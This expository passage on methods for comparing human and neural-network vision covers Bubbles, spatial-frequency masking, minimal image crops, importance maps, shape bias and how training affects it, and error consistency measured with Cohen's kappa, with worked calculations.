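Bonnar, Schyns and Gosselin (2001) used the method on faces in *Understanding Visual Categorization from the Use of Information*. Forty-five students learned to recognise ten people, each photographed with a neutral and a happy expression. One group then had to name the person, another to give the person's gender, and a third to say whether the face was expressive. A program split each face into levels of detail, from coarse blobs to fine lines, and showed each level through its own set of holes. It varied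 the number of holes to keep the students at about 75% correct, so their accuracy would be about 75% when a hole showed a location that made no difference.

Students needed an average of 33 holes to name a person, 20 to judge gender and 15 to judge expression. At the finest level of detail, they used the eyes, mouth and chin for naming, the eye on the left of the picture for gender, and the mouth for expression. All the groups saw the same faces, so which regions were useful depended on the question.

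Bubbles shows which places help an observer answer correctly, while a classification image shows every place that affects the answers. In the day-and-night example, Bubbles would pick out only the top-left square, because revealing the bottom-left one can't help. Murray and Gold prove that, for a linear observer, a Bubbles map is the observer's weights multiplied point by point by the difference between the two pictures, then blurred twice. A classification image therefore contains all the information in the Bubbles map and more. Bubbles could still reveal a network's reliance on grass, as long as the cows in the test pictures are standing on it.

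More seriously, the holes can change how people do the task. Murray and Gold repeated the fat-or-thin experiment with Bubbles, including a version in which all four cuts faced the same way and no square appeared. When eight earlier observers saw these pictures whole, with noise, they all used a single disc. The three people who saw them through holes used two or three discs, presumably because they had to use whichever disc was visible. The maps would wrongly suggest that people normally use several. They also can't show whether the blank gaps matter, because a hole over a blank gap reveals nothing. Results from three people show that such changes happen, but not how common they are. Murray and Gold suggest slightly raising or lowering the contrast of every point instead, which leaves the whole picture visible.

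Networks present a similar difficulty, because a face seen through scattered holes is very unlike their training pictures.

### One band of detail at a time

The same problem affects tests of which spatial frequencies observers use. In two experiments described by Murray and Gold, people could read a letter from whichever narrow band of frequencies they were shown, but they relied on one narrow band when they saw the whole letter with noise added. Adding noise is therefore the better way to find out which frequencies observers normally use.

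Researchers measure levels of detail by spatial frequency, the number of cycles from light to dark and back across a picture. Low frequencies give the coarse layout, and high frequencies give the fine detail. In a picture 224 pixels wide, a pattern of 1.75 cycles repeats every 128 pixels, and one of 56 cycles repeats every 4 pixels. An octave is a doubling of frequency, such as from 28 to 56 cycles.

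Critical-band masking adds noise within one range of frequencies and measures how much it takes to spoil recognition. Harvey Fletcher developed it in 1940 to study hearing. Subramanian, Sizikova and colleagues used it to compare 14 people with 76 networks in *Spatial-frequency channels, shape bias, and adversarial robustness* (2023). They converted 1,100 ImageNet photographs to grey and cut the contrast to 20%. They left some without noise and added noise to the rest in one of seven octave-wide bands, at one of four strengths. Observers chose from the usual 16 categories.

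For each band, the researchers found the noise strength that reduced accuracy to 50%. A low threshold means that the observer is easily disturbed by noise in that band. They fitted a bell curve to the seven thresholds and took its width at half its height:

bandwidth in octaves = 2σ√(ln 4)

where σ is the curve's standard deviation in octaves. The bandwidth was 1.00 octave for people, centred in the middle frequencies, with the greatest sensitivity typically around 28 to 56 cycles per picture. The networks ranged from 2.30 octaves, for a vision transformer, to 5.98, for an adversarially trained ResNet-50. The highest frequency in a one-octave band is twice the lowest. In a band of 2.30 octaves it is about five times the lowest, and in one of 5.98 octaves about 63 times. Subramanian and colleagues describe the networks' bands as two to four times as wide as the human one, but their own figures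 go up to almost six times.

Noise that people hardly notice, either very coarse or very fine, can make a network fail. This doesn't necessarily mean the network needs those frequencies to recognise the object, because the noise is also unfamiliar to it. Another limitation is that the human participants took the test online, with unlimited time and no controlled viewing distance.

### Does a narrow band mean more use of shape?

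Networks with narrower bands tended to have a higher shape bias. Bandwidth alone accounted for 29% of the variation in shape bias between networks, and bandwidth, centre and peak sensitivity together accounted for 51%. People seem to fit the trend, since they have the narrowest band and the strongest shape bias.

Subramanian and colleagues define shape bias as the share of all conflict images classified by shape, while the usual score leaves out answers that match neither cue. They give people a score of 0.99, which can't be a share of all the images because people in the original experiment named the shape in only about 78% of them. If the networks were scored as described, their scores aren't on the same scale as the human score.

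Adversarial training also goes against the trend. It can raise a ResNet-50's shape bias a lot, but Subramanian and colleagues found that it widened the spatial-frequency band.

They also suggest that narrowing a network's band might make it more robust. Shao, Ren and colleagues (2026) tested this for robustness to adversarial images in *Dissociating spatial frequency reliance from adversarial robustness advantages*. They started with networks that earlier researchers had trained to resemble activity in the human visual cortex. They used the frequencies in the adversarial alterations that fooled each network to estimate which frequencies it relied on. The more a network relied on the human band, the more robust it was, with a rank correlation of 0.98.

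They then trained new networks to favour that band. In 30% or 50% of the training pictures, they scrambled the positions of the patterns at all other frequencies, so only the human band still showed the object. The networks came to rely more on the band but became less robust, especially when 50% of the pictures were scrambled. Favouring low frequencies instead improved robustness a little. The near-perfect correlation was therefore misleading about the effect of changing the frequencies a network used.

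In *Low-Pass Filtering Improves Behavioral Alignment of Vision Models*, Wolff, Klein and colleagues (2026) blurred the test pictures for a large version of CLIP without retraining it. The model's shape bias rose steadily from 0.60 as the blur increased. They argue that blurring makes the comparison with people fairer, because the human eye and brain also lose fine detail, especially in a 200-millisecond glimpse.

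The blur that brought CLIP's mistakes closest to people's had a standard deviation of 2.5 pixels, which is hard to reconcile with the human frequency band that Subramanian and colleagues found. In an image 224 pixels wide, that blur leaves about 15% of the contrast at 28 cycles per image and almost none at 56, so it removes most of the band that people supposedly depend on. Viewing time may explain the conflict, since people saw the images only briefly in one experiment and could look for as long as they liked in the other.

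A related test measures contrast sensitivity, which is how faint a pattern can be before an observer stops detecting it. *Contrast Sensitivity in Multimodal Large Language Models* (2025) measured this in language-capable models at each spatial frequency by combining a model's answers to several wordings of the question. People are most sensitive at about 4 to 6 cycles per degree of the visual field. Some models also peaked at intermediate frequencies, while others had curves that were flat or only rose or fell. These curves show which patterns a model can detect, but it may not use all of them to name an object.

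### Cropping until recognition fails

The recognition gap, described earlier, comes from a search for the smallest piece of a picture that people can still name. Ullman, Assif and colleagues (2016), in *Atoms of recognition in human and computer vision*, argue that every part of such a piece is essential, so trimming it slightly can reveal what recognition depended on. The search needs many people, because anyone who has seen a larger piece already knows the answer. According to the Weizmann Institute's *Less than Meets the Eye*, thousands of people took part.

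The search is easy to automate with a network. *A novel feature-scrambling approach reveals the capacity of convolutional neural networks* (2022) starts from a correctly classified picture and makes four overlapping crops, each with 75% of the picture's width and height. It enlarges the crops to the network's input size and keeps cropping those that the network still classifies correctly. After four rounds, each crop covers about a tenth of the original area.

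Funke and colleagues showed with BagNet-33 that whether people or networks have the sharper drop in recognition depends largely on who chose the crops. In *On the Minimal Recognizable Image Patch* (2020), Fonaryov and Lindenbaum also found sharp drops when they used a network to define the smallest recognisable pieces. In *Minimal Images in Deep Neural Networks* (2019), a slight change to a crop could greatly alter a network's confidence, while people recognised both versions about equally often. The networks' crops also differed from people's in size and location. The locations are more informative than the sharpness of the drop because they show which evidence each observer needs.

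*Human–AI Divergence in Ego-Centric Action Recognition under Spatial and Spatiotemporal Manipulations* (Rahmaniboldaji, Rybansky and colleagues, 2026) applied the method to short first-person videos of people working in kitchens. Participants typed what the person was doing, and the researchers kept cropping the videos until fewer than half of the participants got it right. They compared the answers with those of Side4Video, a video model built on CLIP's image network.

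At the last cut, human accuracy fell by 31 to 43 percentage points, depending on the action, while the change in the model's confidence ranged from a gain of 2 points to a loss of 19. This difference is weak evidence because the researchers had again used people to choose the crops. They also compared the share of people who were right with the model's confidence, which sometimes started too low to fall as far as human accuracy did (a confidence of 15%, for example, can't fall by 40 points).

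The contents of the crops are better evidence. In one video the correct answer was "put". When a crop kept most of the hand and the object it was moving but only 4% of the visible area of the surrounding objects, the model changed its answer to "close". When another crop kept 79% of the surrounding objects but only 3% of the moving object and 0.6% of the hand, the model still answered "put". Most users would expect a model to recognise "put" from the hand and the object it moves.

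The same thing happened in other videos. The visible share of the moving object fell by an average of 14.4 percentage points when the model went from right to wrong, and by almost as much, 13.7 points, when it stayed right. When people failed, the share had fallen by 24 points. The model's failures coincided with the loss of surroundings, colour and motion together, so the researchers couldn't isolate one cue.

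### Asking people where to look

Researchers can also ask people which parts of a picture matter. Some adapted Bubbles so that people choose the holes themselves. *BubbleView* (2017) describes one version in which people uncovered parts of a blurred picture until they could identify the object.

In ClickMe, a game that Drew Linsley and colleagues introduced in 2018, people teach a network to recognise objects by highlighting the regions they consider informative. *Better artificial intelligence does not mean better models of biology* (2025) reports that different people's maps of these regions agreed closely. The highlighted regions also helped people recognise the objects more than regions that merely stand out did. Still, the maps record what people believe is important, which may not be what they use to recognise objects.

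To make a comparable map for a network, researchers usually calculate how much the network's output would change if each pixel changed slightly, then smooth the result. They then correlate this map with the human one. In the 2025 paper, an adversarially trained ResNet-50 matched the human maps best, accounting for about 50% of their variation.

There is no single correct way to calculate the network's map. *Not Too Generative, Not Too Discriminative* (2026) used ClickMe to test classifiers that work on a compressed version of the picture. It calculated importance from the compressed version so that the compression step wouldn't dominate the map. A poor match with people can therefore come from the calculation as well as from the model.

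*Harmonizing the object recognition strategies of deep neural networks with humans* (Fel, Felipe and colleagues, 2022) compared 84 ImageNet networks with human data from three collections. The more accurate networks tended to match people less well. The researchers then developed the "neural harmonizer", which trains a network to match human importance maps as well as the correct labels. They report that it improved both the match and accuracy, so the trade-off they had found can be avoided.

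### The same place, a different cue

*Sparks of Explainability* (2025) separates where an observer finds evidence from how the observer combines it into an answer. Importance maps mainly show where the observer finds evidence. Suppose people highlight a cow's head. One network could use the outline of the ears and another the hair between them, and both networks' maps could match the human map almost perfectly. Training a network to match the human map would teach it to use the head, but it could still rely on the hair.

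Relying on the same image regions as people doesn't guarantee using the same evidence, as adversarially trained ResNet-50s show. One had the best match with people's importance maps. Another had the widest frequency band of the 76 networks in the masking study, which made its band the least like people's. Kim and colleagues found that a third was less sensitive to shape than an ordinary ResNet-50. The strength of the adversarial training differed between studies, so a single network may not have all three properties.

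Shao and colleagues suggest a similar explanation for their spatial-frequency result. Training a network to favour the human band may teach it where to find information but not which information to extract. Most of these networks had representations no more similar to human brain activity than those of ordinary networks.

A mismatch between maps is easier to interpret than a match. If a network's answer depends almost entirely on the grass, it can't be relying much on the cow's outline. When the maps match, the tester can suppress one cue inside the shared region, for example by smoothing the hair on the cow's head while keeping the outline of its ears.

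## How training, architecture and prompts change the preference for shape

Training on Stylized-ImageNet raised ResNet-50's shape bias from 22% to 81%, so training can change a CNN's preference for texture. But repainting the dataset's million photographs changes many things about them at once, so researchers have to change one factor at a time to find out what causes a preference.

### Crops, colours and blur

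Engineers usually alter each training picture at random, which is called data augmentation. The standard method is random cropping, in which a program cuts out a piece covering 8% to 100% of the picture and enlarges it. Hermann and colleagues suspected that this teaches networks to ignore shape, because a small piece of a large dog shows the fur but not the outline. When they trained four CNNs on central crops instead, shape bias rose in all four. ResNet-50's rose from 19.5% to 28.4%, but its ImageNet accuracy fell from 76.6% to 70.7%.

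Distorting the colours, blurring the picture and adding noise also raised shape bias, and the effects added up. Each row below keeps the changes from the rows above it.

| Training of ResNet-50 | Shape answers | Texture answers | Shape bias | ImageNet accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 11.7% | 48.4% | 19.5% | 76.6% |
| + colour distortion | 15.3% | 44.2% | 25.8% | 76.9% |
| + blur | 17.2% | 38.8% | 30.7% | 76.8% |
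| + noise | 20.1% | 35.5% | 36.1% | 75.9% |
| + no crops smaller than 64% | 29.1% | 30.7% | 48.7% | 73.5% |
| + distortions in more of the pictures | 33.3% | 27.1% | 55.2% | 72.0% |
| + training three times as long | 38.3% | 23.3% | 62.2% | 71.1% |

Shape answers more than tripled, while the share of answers matching neither cue stayed close to 40%. The network gave shape answers where it had previously given texture answers, so its shape bias didn't rise just because it got worse at recognising texture, as can happen. It may still have been using local shape.

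Most photographs in ImageNet are sharp and well lit, while people also see objects in dim light and from far away. Hermann and colleagues suggest that the difference between people and CNNs may come mainly from what they have seen and less from how they work internally.

### The training task

Another possible cause is training networks to name ImageNet's classes, since attending to fur may help them tell apart a hundred breeds of dog. Hermann and colleagues therefore trained ResNet-50 on four tasks that don't use labels. In the rotation task, the network must identify which way up a picture is. In Exemplar and SimCLR, it must produce similar numbers for altered copies of the same photograph. In BigBiGAN, it learns alongside an image generator. The researchers then froze the convolutional layers and trained only the later ones to name ImageNet classes, so that they could run the conflict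 test on every network.

| Task | Shape answers | Texture answers | Shape bias |
|---|---|---|---|
| Naming the class | 13.5% | 48.2% | 21.9% |
| Exemplar | 7.5% | 44.7% | 14.4% |
| BigBiGAN | 17.7% | 37.7% | 31.9% |
| Rotation | 14.2% | 29.8% | 32.3% |
| SimCLR | 17.3% | 29.4% | 37.0% |
| Naming the class, with SimCLR's distortions | 23.1% | 34.0% | 40.4% |

SimCLR produced the highest shape bias of the four tasks without labels. But SimCLR also blurs its training pictures and distorts their colours, and a network that learned to name classes from pictures with the same distortions had an even higher shape bias. The distortions therefore probably matter more than the task. The rotation result is weaker than its score suggests, because the network mostly gave fewer texture answers than the ordinary network and hardly any more shape answers.

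### Shape information that the answers don't reflect

Hermann and colleagues also tested whether networks that answer by texture still contain information about shape. They showed conflict images to an ordinary network and recorded the numbers in one of its layers. Then, without changing the network, they trained one simple classifier to name the shape from those numbers and another to name the texture.

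The classifiers named the shape correctly for 77.9% of the images and the texture for 65.6% when they used the output of AlexNet's convolutional layers. AlexNet itself gave the shape as its answer for only 19.3%. When the classifiers used ResNet-50's output from just before the final averaging step, they named the shape correctly for 66.2% and the texture for 80.9%, while ResNet-50 itself gave the shape for 16.3%. In both networks, the classifiers' accuracy on shape fell in the last layers, so these layers seem to discard some of the information about shape.

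Finding shape information inside a network doesn't show that the network's answers depend on shape. A medical model could encode a tumour's full outline and still base its diagnosis on something else.

If a network already holds information about shape, a little retraining might be enough to change its preference. Mummadi, Subramaniam and colleagues (2021) tested this in *Does Enhanced Shape Bias Improve Neural Network Robustness to Common Corruptions?* with a CNN trained on ordinary photographs. They used repainted pictures to retrain only the numbers that rescale and shift the signals between its layers, and left its filters unchanged. This raised shape bias considerably. They conclude that ordinary CNNs learn to detect shape but give it little weight.

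### Transformers and very large models

Vision transformers usually have a higher shape bias than CNNs, and very large models and image generators have the highest. The scores below come from *Intriguing Properties of Generative Classifiers* (Jaini, Clark and Geirhos, 2023) and *Can We Talk Models Into Seeing the World Differently?* (Gavrikov, Lukasik and colleagues, 2025). All the models date from 2023 or earlier, so the scores are out of date.

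| Model | Training | Shape bias |
|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | ImageNet | 22% |
| ViT-B/16, a vision transformer | a larger version of ImageNet first | 45% |
| CLIP, built on a ResNet-50 | images with text | 20% |
| CLIP, built on a large vision transformer | images with text | 62% |
| The same transformer | further training on ImageNet | 32% |
| ViT-22B, a transformer with 22 billion adjustable numbers | 4 billion images | 87% |
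| Parti, an image generator | images with text | 92% |
| Stable Diffusion, an image generator | images with text | 93% |
| Imagen, an image generator | images with text | 99% |

Most of these models differ in design, size and training data at once, so the table can't show which difference produced the higher scores. With the design unchanged, further training on ImageNet cut the CLIP transformer's shape bias by almost half, which suggests that ImageNet itself encourages the use of texture. Larger models don't always score higher. In one family of CLIP-like models, a version with 5 billion parameters scored 66% and one with 8 billion scored 58%.

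The evidence on architecture is mixed. Hermann and colleagues replaced every convolution in a ResNet-50 with attention, the operation that transformers use to exchange information between positions. Shape bias was 20.2% with attention and 23.2% with convolution. But each position could exchange information only with its close neighbours, unlike the patches in a vision transformer. So convolution isn't needed for a preference for texture, but a full transformer might behave differently.

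Training with text doesn't always strengthen the preference for shape, as the low score of CLIP's ResNet-50 version shows. However, *Language Guidance for Supervised Vision Training* (2026) reports that, on a set of small pictures, ordinary image models relied mostly on texture, while models trained with language guidance moved markedly towards shape.

### Image generators as classifiers

Imagen and Stable Diffusion are diffusion models, which learn to make pictures by removing noise. Jaini and colleagues turned them into classifiers without any further training. They added noise to a test picture and had the model remove it 16 times, each time with a prompt naming a different category, such as "A bad photo of a dog". The answer is the category whose reconstruction comes closest to the original:

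answer = the category y with the smallest average of w × ‖x − x̂(y)‖²

Here x is the picture, x̂(y) is the reconstruction for category y, and w is a weight that depends on the amount of noise. The average covers many random noise patterns. Parti instead directly calculates how probable the picture is for each prompt.

All three generators scored within the range of individual people, 92% to 99%. Jaini and colleagues suspected that the noise in diffusion training hides fine texture and leaves the outline. They trained a ResNet-50 on ImageNet with similar noise, and its shape bias rose from 21% to 57%. It reached 78% when they added noise to the test pictures too, so more than a third of the total increase came from changing the test pictures.

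Wolff and colleagues offer a simpler explanation for Imagen's score. The version of Imagen in the test takes pictures of 64 by 64 pixels, and shrinking a picture that much removes fine texture. When they shrank pictures to that size and enlarged them again before giving them to a large version of CLIP, the model's shape bias rose from 60% to 91%. Blurring the pictures instead raised the bias to 96%, the same as people's. CLIP doesn't generate pictures, so a model doesn't need generative training to reach a human-like score.

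But this doesn't explain the other two generators. Stable Diffusion received pictures of 512 by 512 pixels and Parti 256 by 256, both larger than the usual 224, and they still scored 93% and 92%. Their prompts may have contributed to these scores. CLIP scored 80% in the same study when it used one prompt for each category, but 57% when the researchers averaged over 80 prompts. Gavrikov and colleagues found little difference with other prompts, so the effect may depend on the wording.

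*Not Too Generative, Not Too Discriminative* tests the effect of the training task alone. The researchers used networks that output both the probability of each class and a measure of how probable the picture is. A setting called α controls how much each output counts in training. At α = 0, the network learns only to name classes, and at α = 1 it learns only which pictures are probable. The researchers trained 11 networks of the same design on the same ImageNet pictures, changing only α.

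Shape bias rose steadily with α, to about 70%. The researchers also used each network to adjust the conflict images in small steps, towards pictures to which it assigned a higher probability. This raised shape bias further at α = 0.3 and above but had almost no effect at α = 0. Their explanation is that a network can identify many objects from small patches of texture, but needs the whole arrangement to estimate how probable a picture is.

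The study mainly concludes that networks resemble people most when their training mixes the two tasks. Across six comparisons with people, the best value of α ranged from 0.3, for matching the regions that people highlight in ClickMe, to 0.8, for matching how people's answers vary on ambiguous pictures. The conflict images support this conclusion less strongly, because shape bias kept rising over the whole range that the researchers could measure. They couldn't measure it at α = 1 because that network had never learned to name anything.

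### Rewording the question

Users can try to change a vision-language model's preference by changing the prompt. Gavrikov and colleagues showed the conflict images to such models and asked "Which option best describes the image?", followed by the 16 categories. Shape bias ranged from 48% for OpenAI's GPT-4V to 74% for a version of InstructBLIP, an openly available model, and averaged about 62%. The average was about 64% when the models wrote short captions instead. All the models date from early 2024 or before, so these scores may not hold for the models of late 2026.

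Most of these vision-language models join an image model, often CLIP, to a language model. Their shape bias ranged from 9.5 points below to 7.4 points above that of their image model alone, so the language model affects the choice between shape and texture. It also seems to discard the cue it doesn't choose. In the three models whose probabilities the researchers examined, nearly all the probability went to a single answer. For one of them, LLaVA-NeXT 7B, the two most probable answers were the shape and the texture for only 17.7% of the images.

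The researchers then asked the models to "identify the primary shape in the image", or to identify the primary texture. They also had another language model search for better prompts. It proposed a prompt, received the resulting shape bias and accuracy, and tried again. The table shows the range for InternVL-Chat 1.1, another openly available model.

| Method | Lowest shape bias | Highest shape bias |
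|---|---|---|
| Rewording the prompt | 49% | 72% |
| Changing the picture | 6% | 92% |

The model's shape bias was 68% with the neutral question, so rewording could lower it by 19 points but raise it by only about 4. The share of answers that matched either cue hardly changed, so the model was switching between cues and not just making more mistakes. However, the search used the same images as the final test, so the prompts it found might work less well on new ones.

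Changing the picture had a much larger effect. Shuffling squares of 28 by 28 pixels gave the lowest shape score, and adding noise gave the highest. But these changes also reduced accuracy, and the strongest ones almost destroyed one of the cues. A model that answers by shape because the texture is almost gone hasn't changed its preference.

People also follow instructions only partly. When Geirhos and colleagues told participants to ignore shape and answer by texture, participants' shape bias fell from 96% to about 70%, a slightly larger drop than InternVL's.

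### Which factors are causes

Researchers have varied random crops, colour distortion, blur, noise and repainting while keeping the network's design the same, which gives good causal evidence of their effects. One study did the same with the balance between generative training and naming classes, again giving good causal evidence. The effects of prompts and changes to the test picture are also direct, because the model stays the same.

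The evidence that transformers and larger models have a stronger preference for shape is mostly correlational. Transformers score higher than CNNs on average, and the largest models score higher still, but these models usually also learn from more images. *Clarifying Myths About the Relationship Between Shape Bias, Accuracy, and Robustness* (2024) concludes that data augmentation has a much larger effect than the type of network or the training task.

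### Does a higher shape bias make a network more robust?

Geirhos and colleagues credited shape bias with making networks more robust, meaning more accurate on noisy, blurred or otherwise degraded pictures. The improvement could instead come from the greater variety of the repainted pictures used in training.

Mummadi and colleagues tested whether robustness comes from shape bias or from the variety of styles in repainted pictures. They trained a small ResNet on 20 ImageNet classes in three versions, using photographs alone, photographs with repainted pictures, or photographs with edge maps. Edge maps are line drawings of the photographs, which remove texture without adding a variety of styles. Out of 400 conflict images, the network trained only on photographs classified 63 by shape, the one with repainted pictures 144, and the one with edge maps 155. If shape bias produced robustness, the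 edge maps should have helped at least as much as the repainting, but only the repainting clearly improved robustness.

They then painted random styles onto the edge maps, which gave the highest shape bias. To get the best robustness, they had to blend the original photographs back into these pictures, which sharply reduced shape bias. They conclude that variety of style makes the networks robust and that the higher shape bias is a by-product. The experiment used a small network and few classes, but later results from larger models agree with it. The accuracies below are averages over 17 sets of altered pictures, such as sketches and pictures with noise or low contrast.

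| Change | Shape bias | Accuracy on altered pictures |
|---|---|---|
| Training ResNet-50 with noise | 21% → 57% | 56% → 57% |
| Training and testing ResNet-50 with noise | 21% → 78% | 56% → 43% |
| Blurring the test pictures for CLIP | 60% → 96% | 78% → 72% |

The first two rows come from Jaini and colleagues and the third from Wolff and colleagues. Shape bias rose by at least 36 points in every case, but accuracy either barely improved or fell. Even on sketches, where shape should help most, the benefit of more shape bias seems to level off. In experiments by Hermann and colleagues, accuracy rose from 22.4% to 30.9% as shape bias increased to 48.7%, then stayed about the same as shape bias rose to 62.2%.

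The correlation between shape bias and accuracy also depends on which networks researchers compare. Among 16 CNNs of different designs, Hermann and colleagues found that those with higher ImageNet accuracy had a higher shape bias. In *Can Biases in ImageNet Models Explain Generalization?*, Gavrikov and Keuper (2024) compared 48 ResNet-50s that differed only in training and found that those with a higher shape bias were less accurate on ordinary photographs. Better designs may extract shape more effectively, while training methods that push a fixed design towards shape tend to reduce its accuracy.

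Gavrikov and Keuper also tested the networks on corrupted pictures, sketches, paintings and adversarial images. Neither shape bias, the width of the frequency band, nor a preference for coarse or fine detail predicted performance across all of these tests. Some relationships held only for networks with adversarial training, and others only for networks without it. A developer who wants a network to cope with fog or camera noise should therefore test it on such pictures rather than rely on a high shape bias.

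## Error consistency: how the measure works

A network can be as accurate as people but fail on different pictures. Comparing their mistakes picture by picture can reveal this, and the tester doesn't need to suspect a particular cue beforehand.

The idea comes from research on hearing. In 1964, David Green argued that psychophysics should try to predict a person's response to each individual stimulus. He called this approach "molecular" and used "molar" for studies that predict averages over many trials. According to *Beyond accuracy*, Green also expected accuracy to stop being a good way to judge models once they improved. This has happened in image recognition, where people and networks both name nearly all ordinary photographs correctly. *Are Deep Neural Networks Adequate Behavioural Models of Human Visual Perception?* calls predicting responses to single images "a much stricter requirement"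 than matching people's accuracy. Shape bias is also a molar measure, since two models could both choose shape in 60% of their counted answers but on different pictures.

Some earlier researchers had compared people and networks image by image. In a 2016 study of shape, for example, Jonas Kubilius and colleagues pooled their participants' answers before making the comparison, and their measure rose automatically when people and networks were both more accurate. *Beyond accuracy* introduced error consistency, which compares two individual observers and corrects for the agreement that their accuracies alone would produce.

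### From agreement to κ

The calculation uses only whether each answer was right or wrong. Suppose a person and a network each classify the same 200 silhouettes. The person gets 75% right and the network 54%, which were the averages for people and for ResNet-50 on the silhouettes described earlier. The counts inside this table are invented:

| | Network right | Network wrong | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
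| Person right | 89 | 61 | 150 |
| Person wrong | 19 | 31 | 50 |
| Total | 108 | 92 | 200 |

The two agree when both are right or both are wrong, which happens on 89 + 31 = 120 of the 200 images. The observed agreement is therefore 0.60.

Some of this agreement is due to chance. If the person's mistakes had nothing to do with the network's, the probability that both were right on an image would be the product of their accuracies, p₁ and p₂. The probability that both were wrong would be the product of their error rates:

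chance agreement = p₁p₂ + (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂)

Here that is 0.75 × 0.54 + 0.25 × 0.46 = 0.405 + 0.115 = 0.52. Error consistency, written κ (kappa), is the share of the possible improvement over chance that the two observers achieved:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) ÷ (1 − chance agreement)

In the example, κ = (0.60 − 0.52) ÷ (1 − 0.52) = 0.08 ÷ 0.48, or about 0.17. Counting disagreements gives the same result. Chance would produce 96 in 200 images, and there were 80, or one-sixth fewer.

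A κ of 1 means the observers were right and wrong on the same images. A κ of 0 means they agreed as often as chance predicts, and a negative κ means they agreed less often than that. The formula is Cohen's kappa, which Jacob Cohen published in 1960. Social scientists and doctors use it to measure agreement between raters. They normally compare the labels the raters gave, while error consistency compares only whether each answer was right or wrong.

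The name "error consistency" is slightly misleading because the formula also counts images that both observers got right. *Beyond accuracy* defends the name on the grounds that when both observers are usually right, their few errors are the most informative trials.

### How accuracy limits κ

In the example, the person was right on 42 more images than the network, so they had to disagree on at least 42 images. The most they could agree is therefore 158 ÷ 200, or 0.79, and the highest possible κ is (0.79 − 0.52) ÷ 0.48, or about 0.56. In general:

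highest possible agreement = 1 − |p₁ − p₂|

lowest possible agreement = |p₁ + p₂ − 1|

Agreement is lowest when the errors overlap as little as possible. The person made 50 errors and the network 92. If these fell on 142 different images, both would be right on the remaining 58, so they would agree on 29% of the images and κ would be about −0.48.

Now suppose that both observers are right 95% of the time. Each makes ten errors in 200 images, so they can disagree on at most 20 images and must agree on at least 90%. Even this minimum is slightly below the 90.5% agreement expected by chance.

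Because these two observers make so few errors, a single image can also change κ considerably. If they share four of their ten errors, κ is 0.37, and if they share five, it is 0.47. If only one observer makes errors, κ is 0 however many it makes, because observed and chance agreement are equal. If neither makes any, κ is undefined because the formula divides zero by zero.

The table gives the highest κ that different accuracies allow.

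| | Network 54% right | Network 75% right | Network 95% right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Person 50% right | 0.92 | 0.50 | 0.10 |
| Person 75% right | 0.56 | 1 | 0.27 |
| Person 95% right | 0.12 | 0.27 | 1 |

These limits can make comparisons unfair. Two people usually have similar accuracies, so their κ can be high. A network that is much better or much worse than people at recognising a certain kind of picture will have a low κ with them, whichever pictures it gets wrong. Klein, Meven and colleagues (2025), in *Quantifying Uncertainty in Error Consistency*, point out that earlier comparisons included many pairs with mismatched accuracies. Interpreting a low κ therefore requires looking at both accuracies.

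### κ as the share of copied answers

Klein and colleagues also give κ a more concrete meaning. Imagine that a network copies a person's result on a random share c of the images, so that it is right where the person is right and wrong where the person is wrong. On the other images it is right or wrong independently of the person, but with the same accuracy. The two always agree on the copied images and agree at the chance rate on the rest:

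observed agreement = c + (1 − c) × chance agreement

Putting this into the formula for κ gives κ = c. So if two observers are equally accurate and κ is 0.3, they agree as often as they would if one copied 30% of its results from the other and produced the rest independently.

When the accuracies differ, κ is the copied share multiplied by a correction factor:

κ = c × [1 − p₁² − (1 − p₁)²] ÷ [1 − chance agreement]

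Here p₁ is the accuracy of the observer being copied. In the silhouette example, the factor is 0.375 ÷ 0.48, or 0.78, so a κ of 0.17 corresponds to copying about 21% of the person's results. The network would have to be right on about 48% of the other images to reach 54% accuracy overall. If the person copied the network instead, the factor would be 1.04 and the copied share about 16%.

The factor is 1 when the copied observer is right half the time. Klein and colleagues therefore recommend making the pictures hard enough that people get about 50% right, so that κ equals the copied share whatever the network's accuracy. This makes κ only partly independent of the difference in accuracy, although they hope for full independence. As the table shows, a network that is right 95% of the time can't have a κ above 0.10 with a person who is right 50% of the time. If it copied more than a tenth of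 the person's results, it would copy too many errors to reach 95%.

### Similar errors without a similar strategy

*Beyond accuracy* describes similar errors as a necessary but not sufficient condition for a similar strategy. To show why they aren't sufficient, it uses two sorting algorithms, Quicksort and Mergesort. They work in different ways but always produce the same sorted list, so nobody could tell them apart by their output.

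With pictures, a more common problem is that some are hard for any observer. Suppose 100 of 200 pictures are clear and 100 are very dark. One observer uses the object's outline and another uses its texture. Both correctly name all the clear pictures and half of the dark ones, but which dark ones each gets right is unrelated. Both are right 75% of the time, so chance agreement is 0.625. Their observed agreement is 0.75, because they agree on every clear picture and half of the dark ones. This gives a κ of 0.33, even though they use different cues and their errors on the dark pictures are unrelated.

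A positive κ therefore shows that two observers find some of the same pictures difficult, but not that they use the same cue. Calculating κ separately for pictures of similar difficulty removes part of the problem. In this example, κ would be 0 on the dark pictures alone. Xu, Dickens and colleagues (2026), in *Do Machines Fail Like Humans?*, warn against pooling different levels of distortion for a similar reason. But pictures with the same level of blur or noise still differ in difficulty, so some of the problem will remain.

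### Different errors from the same strategy

The claim that observers with similar strategies must make similar errors holds only if each observer always responds to a given picture in the same way. People don't, because they sometimes blink, lose concentration or click on the wrong icon.

If two people with identical strategies were both right on the same 80% of images and wrong on the rest, their κ would be 1. If each of them also randomly lapsed on one trial in ten, and lapses counted as wrong answers, their accuracy would fall to 72% and their κ to about 0.64, even though their strategies were still the same.

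On very hard pictures, nearly every answer is a guess, so κ would be near 0 even between people with the same strategy. *Beyond accuracy* says that zero error consistency implies different strategies, but this holds only if both observers sometimes make errors and their answers aren't mostly random.

Lapses can also raise κ. People tend to make more errors towards the end of an experiment because they get tired. If everyone saw the pictures in the same order, these errors would fall on the same pictures and look like a shared strategy. *Beyond accuracy* recommends shuffling the order separately for each person.

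### The human ceiling

Because people are inconsistent, researchers judge a model's κ with people against the human ceiling, which is the κ between two people on the same images, rather than against 1. In the silhouette example, a κ of 0.17 between the person and the network would be low if pairs of people reached 0.50, but respectable if they reached 0.20.

Xu, Dickens and colleagues divide the agreement between model and person by the agreement between people, separately for each kind and strength of distortion:

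alignment ratio = model–human agreement ÷ human–human agreement

With a human ceiling of 0.34, the network in the example would have a ratio of 0.5. Xu, Dickens and colleagues also grouped the distortions by how much each one reduced human accuracy. The ceiling varied between groups. In the hardest group, people did no better than guessing and hardly agreed with one another. The researchers left this group out when they compared models, because nothing can be learned about a model from low agreement there. Also, when the ceiling is close to zero, a small change in it changes the ratio a lot.

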